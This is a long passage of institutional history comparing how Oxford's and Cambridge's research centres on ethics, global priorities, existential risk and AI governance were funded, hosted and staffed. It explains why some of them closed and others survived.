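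The institute may have closed because its money ran out. From 2020 Open Philanthropy made it at least one grant a year, usually of between £2m and £2.6m, but its list of grants includes none after October 2023. If the institute was spending about £2m a year, it would have been running short at around the time it closed. But it had other funders, and a grant can cover several years. The institute may also have decided to close before the grants stopped, since a funder would not renew its support after such a decision.

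Open Philanthropy's priorities may also have changed. It filed its first three grants to the institute under "Other Areas" and its last three under "Global Catastrophic Risks". By the end, the institute, a centre for academic philosophy and economics, may have been competing for money with projects that tackled those risks more directly.

Leadership is another possible reason for the closure. Greaves had handed over to Vivalt, who later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales became acting director. An institute that cannot find a permanent director may decide to close, particularly if its senior people have jobs to return to.

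The faculty could also have ended the institute by declining to renew contracts, as it did with the Future of Humanity Institute, but there is no direct evidence of this. A philosopher who started a four-year contract in early 2022 would have been due to stay until early 2026, so not every contract would have expired by July 2025. Some fellows may have left early, as the institute had encouraged them to do. The institute did not complain about the faculty in its closing notice, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute blamed the faculty by name in its own. That is weak evidence of an amicable end, because researchers who hope to keep working at Oxford have good reason to be polite.

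### The Uehiro centre and its move to the division

The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics studied moral questions in medicine, technology and public policy. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese non-profit, began funding it in 2003. The centre was part of the Faculty of Philosophy for about two decades, slightly longer than the Future of Humanity Institute.

On 1 October 2024 the Uehiro Oxford Institute replaced the Uehiro centre. Oxford Humanities (2024) announced that the new institute would sit in the Humanities Division, keep strong links with Philosophy, and work with psychiatrists, lawyers and political scientists, among others. *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, explained the move as recognition that ethical questions need several disciplines. The centre had a milder form of the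 mismatch Bostrom had complained about, and the university solved it by giving the new institute a different host.

A new gift from the foundation paid for the institute and supports postdoctoral fellowships, senior appointments and graduate scholarships. The university did not give the sum in its announcement, and it is unclear how much of the money is an endowment and how much is for spending.

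The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) lists around 30 paid staff, several of them part-time, and 19 doctoral students. The institute pays fourteen research fellows wholly or partly from its own funds. Another seven, one of whom left in August 2025, had outside funding. Seven people work in administration or public engagement, a good deal more support staff than the Future of Humanity Institute had in its last years.

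The institute also has enough money to fund projects itself. It now holds an annual competition in which its researchers bid for projects of two to four years. Three won in the first round, including one on how insurers use AI and genetic tests to set prices. The institute still applies for outside money, and is part of a three-year programme on alternatives to prison, for which the Oxford Martin School is providing £991,000.

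It is unclear how many of the posts are permanent. The senior staff include several professors, and most of the new recruits are postdoctoral researchers, some on the three-year projects. The institute appears to combine a long-serving core with fixed-term staff, whereas both of the closed institutes depended mainly on fixed-term researchers.

The move improved the institute's position within the university. Its first director, Roger Crisp, had a seat on the Humanities Divisional Board, and the institute would no longer answer to the Faculty of Philosophy if the two had a dispute. The faculty may still employ some of the institute's staff, however, since the annual report describes one of the new researchers, Federico Bina, as a research fellow there.

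Crisp's term ended this autumn, and Thomas Douglas became interim director on 1 October 2026, according to Oxford Humanities' *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. Crisp remains a senior research fellow and professor. Unlike the Global Priorities Institute, the Uehiro institute had money and other long-serving senior staff when its leadership changed.

The Uehiro institute also seems to have taken over the Derek Parfit Memorial Lectures, named after the Oxford moral philosopher, from the Global Priorities Institute. It lists the June 2025 lecture, held a few weeks before the Global Priorities Institute closed, among its highlights of the year.

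### The Institute for Ethics in AI

Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150m for the humanities in 2019. UK Fundraising's *University of Oxford receives £150m gift for the Humanities* reported that the money was for a building that would bring together the university's humanities programmes and house a new Institute for Ethics in AI. It is unclear how much of the £150m went to the institute, but most of it presumably went to the building.

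The Faculty of Philosophy hosts the institute. The institute's core posts are associate professorships, which at Oxford usually combine a university job with a college fellowship and become permanent after a review in the first few years. The college pays part of the salary and relies on the holder to teach its undergraduates. Carissa Véliz, for example, is an associate professor in the faculty and a fellow of Hertford College.

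An associate professorship protects the person who holds it more than it protects the institute. If the university closed the institute, an associate professor would still have a faculty job and students to teach, so a faculty could not empty the institute by waiting for contracts to run out. Hiring is slower because a faculty and a college both have to agree on the candidate, and narrower because the candidate must be able to teach philosophy students as well as write about AI. A computer scientist would need a comparable post in another department.

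The institute also shares an address with its host faculty, which planned to move into the Schwarzman building. The two closed institutes had ended up in Trajan House with the Centre for Effective Altruism. It is harder to ignore emails from colleagues you see in person, though nobody has published evidence that this made any difference.

### What might separate them

| Institute | Size | Main funder | Posts | State in October 2026 |
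|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | About 40 at its peak | Oxford Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | Mostly two or three years | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | About two dozen staff authors over seven years | Open Philanthropy | One to four years | Closed July 2025 |
| Uehiro Oxford Institute | About 30 staff | Uehiro Foundation | Senior core plus fixed-term fellows | Open, in the Humanities Division |
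| Institute for Ethics in AI | Unclear | Schwarzman's gift | Core of associate professors | Apparently open, in Philosophy |

The two institutes that have lasted both had a major gift from a donor whose name the university displays. A named gift may protect an institute better than other funding does. If Oxford closed the Uehiro institute, it would have to explain itself to a foundation that has been giving for more than twenty years and might give again. Open Philanthropy's large grants to the Future of Humanity Institute did not give it that kind of influence, and they did not save the institute.

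Teaching may also help explain which institutes survived. The Uehiro institute supervises doctoral students and runs a master's course in practical ethics, whose income pays for one of its fellows and part of another. The associate professors at the Institute for Ethics in AI teach undergraduates. Neither of the closed institutes required its researchers to teach. Teaching brings in fees and makes researchers useful to colleagues who have no interest in their research, so the faculty would notice if they left. But permanent posts usually come with teaching, and a university needs secure money to create them. Teaching may therefore be mostly a result of an institute's security and contribute little to it.

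Conventional publication is a less likely explanation for an institute's survival. The Global Priorities Institute published in the most respected philosophy journals and closed after seven years, while the less conventional Future of Humanity Institute lasted nineteen. Good papers may have helped the Global Priorities Institute keep hiring in 2021, but they did not prevent its closure. The Uehiro institute's researchers publish in mainstream journals and with university presses, and the institute runs the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, now in its thirteenth volume.

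People from the other institutes have said much less about relations with the faculty than the Future of Humanity Institute's former staff, perhaps because they had less to say, so comparison is difficult. The Global Priorities Institute was able to hire, which suggests that the faculty trusted it more, at least in 2021.

Both closed institutes had close ties to effective altruism through their shared building, their main funder and some of their staff. The Global Priorities Institute asked longlisted applicants about their interest in the movement. The other two institutes had looser ties. After the collapse of Bankman-Fried's business, these ties may have made the closed institutes harder to defend within the university, though there is no public evidence that they influenced either closure.

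Endowment, teaching and distance from effective altruism all distinguish the surviving institutes from the others, so these four cases cannot show which of these factors mattered. An endowed institute that did no teaching, or a teaching institute that relied on successive grants, would help to separate them, but the faculty has had no clear example of either.

The faculty may also have decided that it no longer wanted to run large research centres. It lost all three of them within sixteen months, the first reportedly because the faculty lacked the capacity to manage it. Nobody there has said this, and the Uehiro centre's move looks more like a promotion than a removal. But if that was the reason, better papers and better conduct would have given the Global Priorities Institute only a little more time.

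## The Oxford Martin School and its AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin School funds research programmes across Oxford, usually for a few years at a time. It was the main funder of the Future of Humanity Institute in the institute's early years, but the Faculty of Philosophy employed the institute's staff. The AI Governance Initiative, which began in 2023, also comes under the School, but the School hosts it directly and employs its researchers.

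### Martin's gift and who runs the School

James Martin made his gift in June 2005. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put it at £60m, or $100m, though later accounts give a slightly higher sterling figure. Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised, and he wanted them to work together on threats such as global warming. A press officer told the magazine that the School was "a virtual school in a way", since it had no central building. The Independent reported that a small full-time staff would commission research from leading experts, which would have made the School mainly a grant-maker.

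In October 2013 the Oxford Martin School moved into the Old Indian Institute, a building in the centre of Oxford with a lecture theatre and seminar rooms. Two years later, most of its researchers still had their offices and laboratories elsewhere in the university, according to *Ideas into Action*, the School's own report on its first ten years.

Charles Godfray, a population biologist, has directed the Oxford Martin School since February 2018. A Management Committee above him is responsible for the School's strategy, oversees its research funding and holds its programmes to account. The School lists seven committee members: the heads of Oxford's four divisions, the two pro-vice-chancellors for research and innovation, and Sarah Whatmore, a professor of environment and public policy. An Advisory Council of prominent outsiders offers advice and support.

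The Management Committee is a more neutral place than a divisional board to take a complaint about a faculty. The Faculty of Philosophy has two votes on the Humanities board, whereas the whole Humanities Division has one of the Management Committee's seven members. But the committee is responsible for the School's own money and programmes, so it could not lift a hiring freeze imposed by a programme's host faculty.

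The School formally reports to Oxford's Social Sciences Divisional Board, whose *Standing Orders* for 2022–23 listed it as a "cross-division unit", separate from the board's 14 departments and faculties. It is unclear how closely the board supervises the School. The head of the division sits on the School's committee and in 2015 chaired it, so a programme director with a grievance against the School would be appealing to someone who helps to run it.

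### How a programme gets its money

The School usually chooses programmes by open competition among Oxford academics. For the 2026 round, according to the School's *Opportunities for research funding*, applicants submitted a two-page outline by 10 February. The Management Committee then shortlisted applicants for full proposals, due in May, and hoped to decide by the end of June so that teams could start in October. Applicants had to show that their research addressed a problem of global significance, met the highest international standard and would have effects outside academia. They also had to explain why the School, rather than another funder, should pay for it.

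The School accepts few of the proposals it receives. Around 2012 it chose six programmes from 330 applications, and the six shared £6.4m, the Oxford Times reported. In 2025 it chose four from more than 60 ideas, or about one in fifteen.

The terms have changed only slightly in recent years:

| Round | Length | Amount | Directors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2–5 years | Up to £1m | At least 20% |
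| 2025 | 1–5 years | Up to £1m | Ideally 20% for the lead director |
| 2026 | 2–5 years | £250,000 to £1m | 5–20% for each applicant |

A full £1m spread over five years is £200,000 a year. At the earlier estimate of about £54,200 per junior researcher, this pays for three, with about £37,000 left for the directors' time and everything else. The School is therefore suited to starting a small group, but a single award could not have supported the Future of Humanity Institute at its peak.

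Funding used to depend on matching money. In 2009 Martin pledged another $50m if other donors would match it, and Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, reported that the university had met the target within a year by finding 30 donors who gave at least $1m each. The School, then called the James Martin 21st Century School, received more than 35 applications for matched funding and chose 19 projects. In a later call, circulated by TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, the School preferred but did not require applicants to find matching money, and offered to help them find it. The 2025 and 2026 calls did not mention matching.

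Applicants still have to explain how their work will continue when the School's money runs out, which is awkward because they also have to show that conventional funders would not easily pay for the idea. They have to argue that nobody else will fund the research now but that somebody will in three years. This can be true if the first results persuade a research council or if a philanthropist becomes interested, as happened with AI safety. It is harder to promise for slower or less fashionable subjects.

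The School's evidence that its approach works is mostly financial. In its ten-year report, which it describes as a celebration, the School says it raised and invested £50m between 2005 and 2015, which helped researchers to raise "a further £184m". It also gives the leverage as 268%, which is consistent with the £184m only if that sum includes the original £50m. In that case, researchers raised about £134m from others. That is still a good return, but some of the 45 teams would presumably have won grants anyway, and the School does not compare them with applicants it turned down.

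### Who employs the researchers

Departments employ most of the people who lead programmes. Under the School's 2026 rules, every applicant needed a permanent contract, or an Oxford contract lasting longer than the proposed research, and at least two applicants had to come from different departments. The School pays for a share of the leaders' time, and they keep their jobs when the programme ends because the School chooses people whose jobs are already secure.

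Other researchers may work for a department or for the School. In 2010 the School was funding a chair in energy materials based in the Department of Materials. The School also advertised a postdoctoral post on technological change, with a closing date in November 2026, in the Institute for New Economic Thinking, an institute at the School. The Faculty of Law asks its members to tell it before they apply to the School, which gives the faculty an early chance to object to extra work.

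The AI Governance Initiative is the clearest case of the School acting as a host unit. An early job advertisement, *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, lists the School as the department and Social Sciences as the division. The manager would report to one of the initiative's directors and to the School's head of administration and finance, and School staff would help with personnel, grants and accounts. *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* (2026) lists the employer as "University of Oxford - Oxford Martin School".

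An inability to employ staff probably does not explain why the Future of Humanity Institute did not move to the School, which was hiring for the AI Governance Initiative by about the time the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the institute's last contracts. More likely, the School did not want an institute with a history of bad relations, or nobody asked it. Earlier, the institute's size would also have been an obstacle, since at its peak it was several times larger than a typical programme.

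As the employer, the School is also responsible for what happens when a contract ends. Oxford employees at risk of redundancy get a redeployment letter from their employing department, which makes them priority candidates for other university jobs. A researcher in a large department might find another project there, but the School's other programmes cover unrelated subjects, from batteries to prisons, so its researchers are more likely to have to look elsewhere.

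### From future technology to the future of work

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology began in 2011, with Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute as its director. It was in effect his second period of funding from the School.

The programme's best-known result came mainly from economics and machine learning rather than philosophy. In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the School, and Maike Osborne, a machine-learning researcher in the Department of Engineering Science, released the working paper *The Future of Employment*. It estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, using a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from examples and gives a probability for each new case. The paper estimated that about 47% of American workers were in occupations with a high probability of automation.

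The paper has been credited to more than one programme. The Kurzweil Library's *Nearly half of US jobs could be at risk of computerization* (2013) credited it to the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. The cover of a later copy names the publisher as the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment. Frey and Osborne directed that programme, which the School dates from 2015. By June 2019 the Oxford Martin School described the paper as the research that had led to a third programme, on the Future of Work, which the School set up with support from the bank Citi.

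The School's model worked here much as intended. It paid for an economist and an engineer to try something speculative, the result became famous, and a company then supported more of the same research. The 47% estimate also drew criticism and competing figures, and Osborne and Frey (2018) revisited it in light of later studies in *Automation and the future of work*. In 2023 they concluded that generative AI had widened the scope for automation but would also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills.

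The researchers' later careers depended on whether a department would employ them. Osborne already had a university post outside the School, and now co-directs the AI Governance Initiative. Frey became an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute and a fellow of Mansfield College, while continuing to direct the Future of Work programme. This was a good outcome, but he had co-written one of the decade's most discussed papers on automation, so his case may not be typical. There is little public information about what happened to the programmes' junior researchers.

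Osborne's unit also got the formal credit. Its REF 2021 submission on the influence of the 47% paper names Osborne as its own researcher and Frey as a collaborator from the School. If departments generally claim results in this way, they have a reason to let their staff take part in School programmes, but the School gets less credit for work it has funded.

Most School programmes have been short. Of the 44 that the School listed in 2015, 15 had already lost their School funding after three to seven years, typically five. Ten of the 44 had started in 2005, and the School was still funding four of those a decade later. The Future of Humanity Institute was one of the two programmes whose funding had ended after seven years, so the School had if anything been generous to it.

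Directors often stay connected with the School after their programmes end. The ethicist Julian Savulescu ran its Institute for Science and Ethics until 2012, when the funding stopped. By 2015 he was co-directing a new programme on infectious disease and another on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming. A well-placed professor can keep a line of research going for years by renaming it and finding new colleagues. Postdoctoral researchers on two-year contracts usually cannot do this, because the rules prevent anyone whose contract will run out from applying.

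### The AI Governance Initiative

The School announced the initiative on 4 September 2023, along with programmes on climate policy and on extracting metals from volcanic fluids. The AI initiative was meant to anticipate the risks of AI and help governments regulate it.

The AI Governance Initiative has two directors from different divisions. Robert Trager studies international relations and is a senior research fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government, in the Social Sciences Division. According to his profile on the initiative's website, he also leads work on international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation outside the university. Michael Osborne is a professor of machine learning in Engineering Science, which belongs to the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division. Fazl Barez, a senior researcher, is technical director.

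The number of staff is not public, but the advertisements give some idea. Between the launch and late 2026 the School advertised at least ten posts:

- a programme manager, for three years
- two postdoctoral researchers, for three years, in what it called a newly formed research group
- one researcher for two years to study how to monitor what computing hardware is doing without exposing private data
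- four researchers, working respectively on causal modelling, risk, law and geopolitics, all on fixed-term contracts
- two researchers for two years to study how to verify that data centres are following rules on computation, as part of a possible international agreement

Some of these people may have replaced others, so the initiative may never have had ten employees at once. Directors, affiliates and doctoral students would add to the total.

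The initiative's funders are only partly known. The School presumably provided the initial funding, which would be at most £1m if its usual limit applied. If the four researchers in the middle group have two-year contracts, the ten posts add up to 23 years of salary, or about £1.25m at the earlier estimate of £54,200 a year. This excludes the directors' time, travel and overheads, and is too low for the senior posts, so the initiative has almost certainly raised money from elsewhere. The School advertised one of the two verification posts as part of a grant-funded project but did not name the funder.

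The School can appoint a lawyer, a political scientist and a machine-learning researcher without considering whether they would fit into a philosophy faculty. This removes a difficulty the Future of Humanity Institute had, but only for junior and mid-level researchers. None of the advertised research posts is permanent or above grade 8. The senior people already have positions elsewhere, and the initiative has not had to create a professorship for a computer scientist.

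Its researchers do work with other departments. The School expected the programme manager to deal regularly with administrators in Engineering Science, the Blavatnik School, and Politics and International Relations. It advertised the hardware-monitoring post as reporting to both directors, helping to advise doctoral students, and working with people in computer science, government and law. An October 2024 event for researchers in technical AI governance included Yarin Gal, who leads one of Oxford's machine-learning groups, and speakers from the School and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It is harder to tell how much of this contact leads to joint research.

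The initiative's publications cover an unusual range of subjects. Recent titles on the Oxford Martin School's list include *Agentic Inequality*, *Token Taxes*, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* and *AutoControl Arena*, which is about building test environments that expose dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A panel drawn only from philosophy or only from engineering would probably struggle to judge all of these papers.

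The initiative also works with policymakers. It held a meeting in New Delhi before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026. The same year, researchers from the School told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems. In *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), the School claims that the initiative's research has informed debates in the UN, EU, UK and US. As evidence that research has become regulation, it cites affiliates' senior roles at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI safety institute. These appointments are better evidence that the initiative chooses or trains people well, because the rules an official writes may owe very little to Oxford's research.

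The School has also spread its AI funding across several groups. In 2024 it funded a programme on detecting attacks on AI systems, and the programme on technological change covers AI too. The School is Oxford's partner in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based in Cambridge. It would still have AI research if the AI Governance Initiative closed, though this would not help the initiative's staff.

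### What the School can and cannot protect

The initiative would probably survive a dispute with Engineering Science or the Blavatnik School. Either could create difficulties for one of the directors and stop supervising joint students, but neither employs the postdoctoral researchers whose job adverts name the Oxford Martin School. The other director could keep running the initiative. The Future of Humanity Institute had no second director to take over when the university suspended Bostrom.

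A dispute with the School would be more serious. As the host unit, the School has much the same powers over the initiative that the Faculty of Philosophy had over the institute, and the initiative's two- and three-year contracts would run out about as quickly as the institute's did. The initiative's best protection is that the School was set up to do this kind of work, whereas a philosophy faculty has a degree course to teach whether or not anyone is studying existential risk. The directors' outside positions would also make it easier to move the research, though their departments would have to agree to take the staff.

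A university hiring freeze would also apply to the School, which is in the Social Sciences Division for personnel purposes. That division's appointments panel considers cases under Oxford's recruitment protocol.

Control of the budget is shared. The programme manager keeps spending within an agreed budget with help from the School's finance staff, and the partner departments have to be consulted about their own people. Having the administrators and researchers in one body ought to make transfers quicker than the one that took the Future of Humanity Institute 308 emails. The initiative's staff have published no complaints, but the initiative is only three years old and current employees seldom publish complaints.

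The initiative's prospects depend mostly on its time limit. Its first three-year contracts should be ending around now, but a grant for a specific project on verification supports new two-year posts that would run into 2028 or 2029. This grant probably gives the initiative less freedom than the School's original money did. A few such grants could keep it open for a long time, provided that funders still want projects in AI governance and somebody spends a good part of each year writing applications.

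## Cambridge's existential-risk centre and the Institute for Technology and Humanity

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded in 2012, seven years after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its founders were Huw Price, Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. They believed existential risks needed far more scientific investigation than they were getting, according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

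Cambridge's existential-risk centre was first hosted by an interdisciplinary humanities centre rather than the Faculty of Philosophy, although one of its founders was a philosopher and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had gone into that university's philosophy faculty. In November 2023 it became part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which covers subjects from history to robotics but reports to a single School.

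### Seed money and a humanities host

The founders announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later, its acting manager reported in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post for effective altruists, that Tallinn's seed donation was paying for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time on grant applications. The donation also bought part of the manager's time from the Future of Humanity Institute, which was to hire part-time staff to cover the gap.

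The two centres worked closely together from the start. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom led the bid with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist. The grant would have paid for a sizeable five-year research programme. By the time of the post, the bid had passed two rounds, and the manager expected to hire a full team the next spring if it passed the last one. The centre had also recruited famous advisers, including Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers.

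The host was the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which belongs to no faculty and agreed to provide logistical support. CRASSH began in 2001 as a way to get Cambridge's faculties and departments talking to each other and to build links with the sciences, according to NetIAS's *Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities*.

CRASSH suited a centre that wanted to study volcanoes, engineered viruses and AI, because CRASSH existed in large part to house projects that fitted no single faculty. A philosophy faculty would have had to decide whether a volcanologist met its standards. The disadvantage was that CRASSH was part of the School of Arts and Humanities, so the centre's scientists had no formal connection through their host to the science departments where they might have looked for permanent jobs.

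### A board of professors

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the centre after his years as an administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute, and OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* lists him as its executive director. He said online, after the Oxford institute had closed, that he had taken the job somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. By his account, he was far from being a professor, and a board of senior professors was already in place. Most of them had little involvement in the field, and their perspectives were quite different from his. The founder whose views were closest to his chose a hands-off role.

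By 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh saw that this might limit his influence on the centre's direction, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. In hindsight, Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that if his goal had been to realise his own vision, he should have continued in research, become a professor and started something smaller a little later. His job in Cambridge was to carry out a shared plan, as one influence among many. The centre turned out quite different from the one he would have designed, though he thinks some of the differences were probably for the better.

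Bostrom had much more freedom in Oxford, but his institute also depended on him much more, as its staff found when the university suspended him. A board of professors spreads authority among several people, who usually have permanent jobs in their own departments and so can argue with a head of School without risking their salaries. They also hear about trouble early if the staff keep them informed. The centre wrote regular reports for its Management Board. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, the public version of one, covers recruitment, policy work, events and publications.

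The evidence that this arrangement has drawbacks is better than the evidence that it protects the centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the drawbacks from his own experience, although he was also defending himself against a critic of his career and said there were things about the Cambridge centres he could not discuss. Nobody has described a dispute in which the board had to protect the centre from its host. The centre may have had fewer disputes, since the man running it had already learned in Oxford how to get on with a host's administrators.

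A junior director would also have had trouble getting his way in a centre with three eminent founders, whatever kind of board it had. Someone with Bostrom's standing might have persuaded the same professors more easily.

### Ten years of Leverhulme money

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in October 2016 to study what AI will mean for humanity. It was a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, with £10m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research (Armstrong, 2017). Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat who was the centre's executive director, told Armstrong in the interview, *AI*, that no single discipline owned the subject and that people from different disciplines first had to learn how to talk to each other.

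Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped to develop the Leverhulme Centre and led one of its programmes. The Leverhulme Centre depended less on any one university than the existential-risk centre did, because three of its four partners were outside Cambridge. The partners also gave it access to engineers. Dorian Peters, an associate director with a background in design, spent two days a week at Imperial helping engineers use the centre's ideas.

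The length of the grant mattered as much as the amount. The £10m came to only £1m a year over ten years, shared between four universities. If Cambridge kept half, it could pay for about nine junior researchers at the earlier estimate of £54,200 each. But the Oxford Martin School's awards last five years at most, whereas a centre with ten years of funding can take on slower work, such as designing a degree and getting the university to approve it. By late 2023 the Leverhulme Centre's part-time master's course in AI ethics was entering its fourth year, with students from technology companies, city councils and the health service. The centre had just launched a second master's, an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms.

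Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre was also part of the School of Arts and Humanities. If the existential-risk centre was still with CRASSH in 2023, both centres were already in the same School when the university decided to put them together.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

The university launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023, with Cave as director. The institute brought together the two existing centres and a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which both builds and studies AI systems. Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing, directs that centre. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, she gave the example of a doctoral student whose algorithms help people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. She wanted people trained in the humanities and social sciences to influence how engineers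 develop AI, and thought working alongside ethicists would make this easier.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity called itself a home for the three centres and a "useful umbrella structure", and said they would continue to work in their own areas. Each kept its name and director. Unlike the Oxford Martin School, the Institute does not run funding competitions, and it set no end date for any of the centres when they joined.

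The University of Cambridge's *School of Arts and Humanities*, an organisation chart from the Institute's first year or so, shows the Institute next to CRASSH, the Language Centre and faculties such as Classics, Divinity and Music. It gives Leverhulme Centre email addresses for the Institute's director and manager. The Leverhulme Centre's office most likely expanded to run all three centres, which would have been cheaper and quicker than setting up a new office.

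Because the Institute belongs to a humanities School, the head of that School has to weigh requests from computer scientists against requests from Classics and Music, and the School office presumably has more experience with the latter. The Department of Computer Science and Technology belongs to a different School, so two heads of School would probably have to agree if the Institute wanted to share a machine learning post with that department. But a handful of AI researchers may get more attention in a humanities School than in one full of engineers.

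### Who runs it

Like other research centres, the Institute is legally part of the university, but it does not seem to have its own regulations in the university's Ordinances. If it has none to rescind, the School and the General Board could probably close it without a Regent House vote. The University of Cambridge's *Humanising Our Digital Futures* describes the three centres as "University Research Centres", which distinguishes them from a faculty's own centres but does not show who can close them.

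In June 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised for a manager to run the Institute's office (*Institute Manager*, 2026). The post is permanent and pays £47,389 to £59,966. The manager oversees planning and budgeting for about £6m of spending a year, manages recruitment, supports grant applications and services the committees. The manager works closely with the Institute's two co-directors but reports to the Deputy Secretary of the School, and the School's personnel team handles the job applications.

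The School is therefore the host unit, although the Institute does much of a host's daily work. This arrangement should be quicker than the Future of Humanity Institute's, because the person who can follow up on a late payment works for the same institute as the researcher who needs it.

However, the same person has a line manager in the School office, and would be working for both sides if the co-directors wanted to hire and the School wanted to save money. The co-directors could decide what the Institute studies and probably which grants it applies for, but the School would have a strong position in any argument about posts.

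It is unclear who appoints the co-directors, or for how long. A faculty's rules usually specify this. A head of School who can choose an institute's director without a fixed procedure has considerable influence over what the institute does. The School may well consult the three centres, since ignoring them would upset professors, but informal consultation depends on the people involved.

### What the degrees bring in

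*Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, an entry in the national register Mapping the Arts and Humanities, updated in July 2026, lists four taught master's courses: AI ethics and society; the ethics of AI, data and algorithms; global risk and resilience; and human-inspired AI. The Institute also offers a PhD in human-inspired AI. All three of its centres seem to have at least one course, since global risk is the existential-risk centre's subject.

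Neither the Institute nor the School publishes how much the fees contribute. As a hypothetical example, if the four courses had 80 students in total paying an average of £15,000, they would bring in £1.2m a year, a fifth of the Institute's spending. The surplus for research would be much smaller, because the university would keep some of the fees for its own costs and the Institute would have to pay teaching staff.

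Teaching could still matter more to the Institute's survival than one would expect from the fees. It is harder for a university to close a master's course with students halfway through than to let a research grant run out. Fees are also unrestricted funding, so a surplus from a master's course could pay a director or cover a researcher's salary for six months between grants.

Teaching also takes time away from research. A researcher on a three-year grant can spend nearly all their time on existential risk, while a lecturer on a master's course has to mark essays and run admissions.

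### Staff and directors in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 53 people. The Institute classed 27 of them as academic staff, and the others were research associates, research fellows and administrators. A £6m budget works out at about £113,000 per person, roughly twice the cost of a junior researcher, so it must also cover costs such as overheads, events, students and the higher salaries of senior staff.

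The job titles show that the Institute can appoint established academics from several disciplines, which the Future of Humanity Institute found very difficult. Its staff include an associate professor who directs a master's course, an assistant professor in trustworthy AI and an assistant professor in the social sciences. The Cambridge institute can offer them academic posts because it has its own students for them to teach, so the posts don't depend on a faculty needing them.

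Several of the most senior people nonetheless have posts elsewhere. In March 2026 the Institute's directory listed Korhonen's chair in the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics. By then she was co-directing the whole Institute with Cave. Her faculty is in the same School as the Institute, so this causes less trouble than a chair in engineering might. By May Rachel Adams was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre and Cave was its academic director, so Cave no longer had to run both the centre and the Institute alone.

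The existential-risk centre (CSER) has had less continuity in its leadership. It announced in May 2023 that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University in New York, would take over in July (CSER, 2023). He left in January 2025 to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia, but remained on the centre's advisory board.

His replacement was offered unusually weak terms. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised the post for one year in the first instance from 13 January 2025, full-time or part-time, and welcomed people on secondment from another employer. After twelve years, the centre still had no permanent post for its director, and it meant to use the year to make a case for one. A candidate with a good job would have had to leave it for one guaranteed year or persuade their employer to agree to a secondment.

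S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, became director in March 2025. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she has tenure at the University of Helsinki. She was still director in May 2026, so the one-year contract must have been extended or replaced. Like the economists on leave at the Global Priorities Institute, a director with tenure elsewhere can risk taking such a job but can also return to their own university, as Connelly did.

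Junior posts have been short too. In 2025 the centre advertised for a research assistant to work with Amadae three days a week, initially for twelve months, partly on nuclear war and partly on AI.

The centre still works on AI, and in June 2026 it published a report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states could misuse advanced systems. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported the main findings in *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. The researchers thought cybercrime was perhaps the most immediate danger, because AI can find software vulnerabilities, write convincing phishing emails and help coordinate attacks that used to need experts. They also worried about disinformation, AI agents that act with little human supervision, and AI help with biological and chemical weapons, although they thought current models could still give only limited help with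 these weapons.

They recommended closer cooperation between governments and AI companies, more openness about the most advanced models, rigorous safety tests before release and more international coordination, but did not ask for a halt to AI development. People who work on AI policy now agree on most of this. The recommendations are also very different from the speculative philosophy that made Bostrom's institute famous. That may be partly because of the board and partly because the subject has changed, since governments were asking for practical advice by 2026.

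### When the Leverhulme grant ends

If the ten years of Leverhulme funding ran from the centre's launch, they end this month. The Institute as a whole could probably absorb the loss, since the grant averaged £1m a year across four universities, and even if Cambridge had kept all of it, that would be a sixth of the Institute's £6m. The loss would matter more to the Leverhulme Centre, because the grant was its main support in its early years and a ten-year grant can pay for core staff who are not tied to a particular project.

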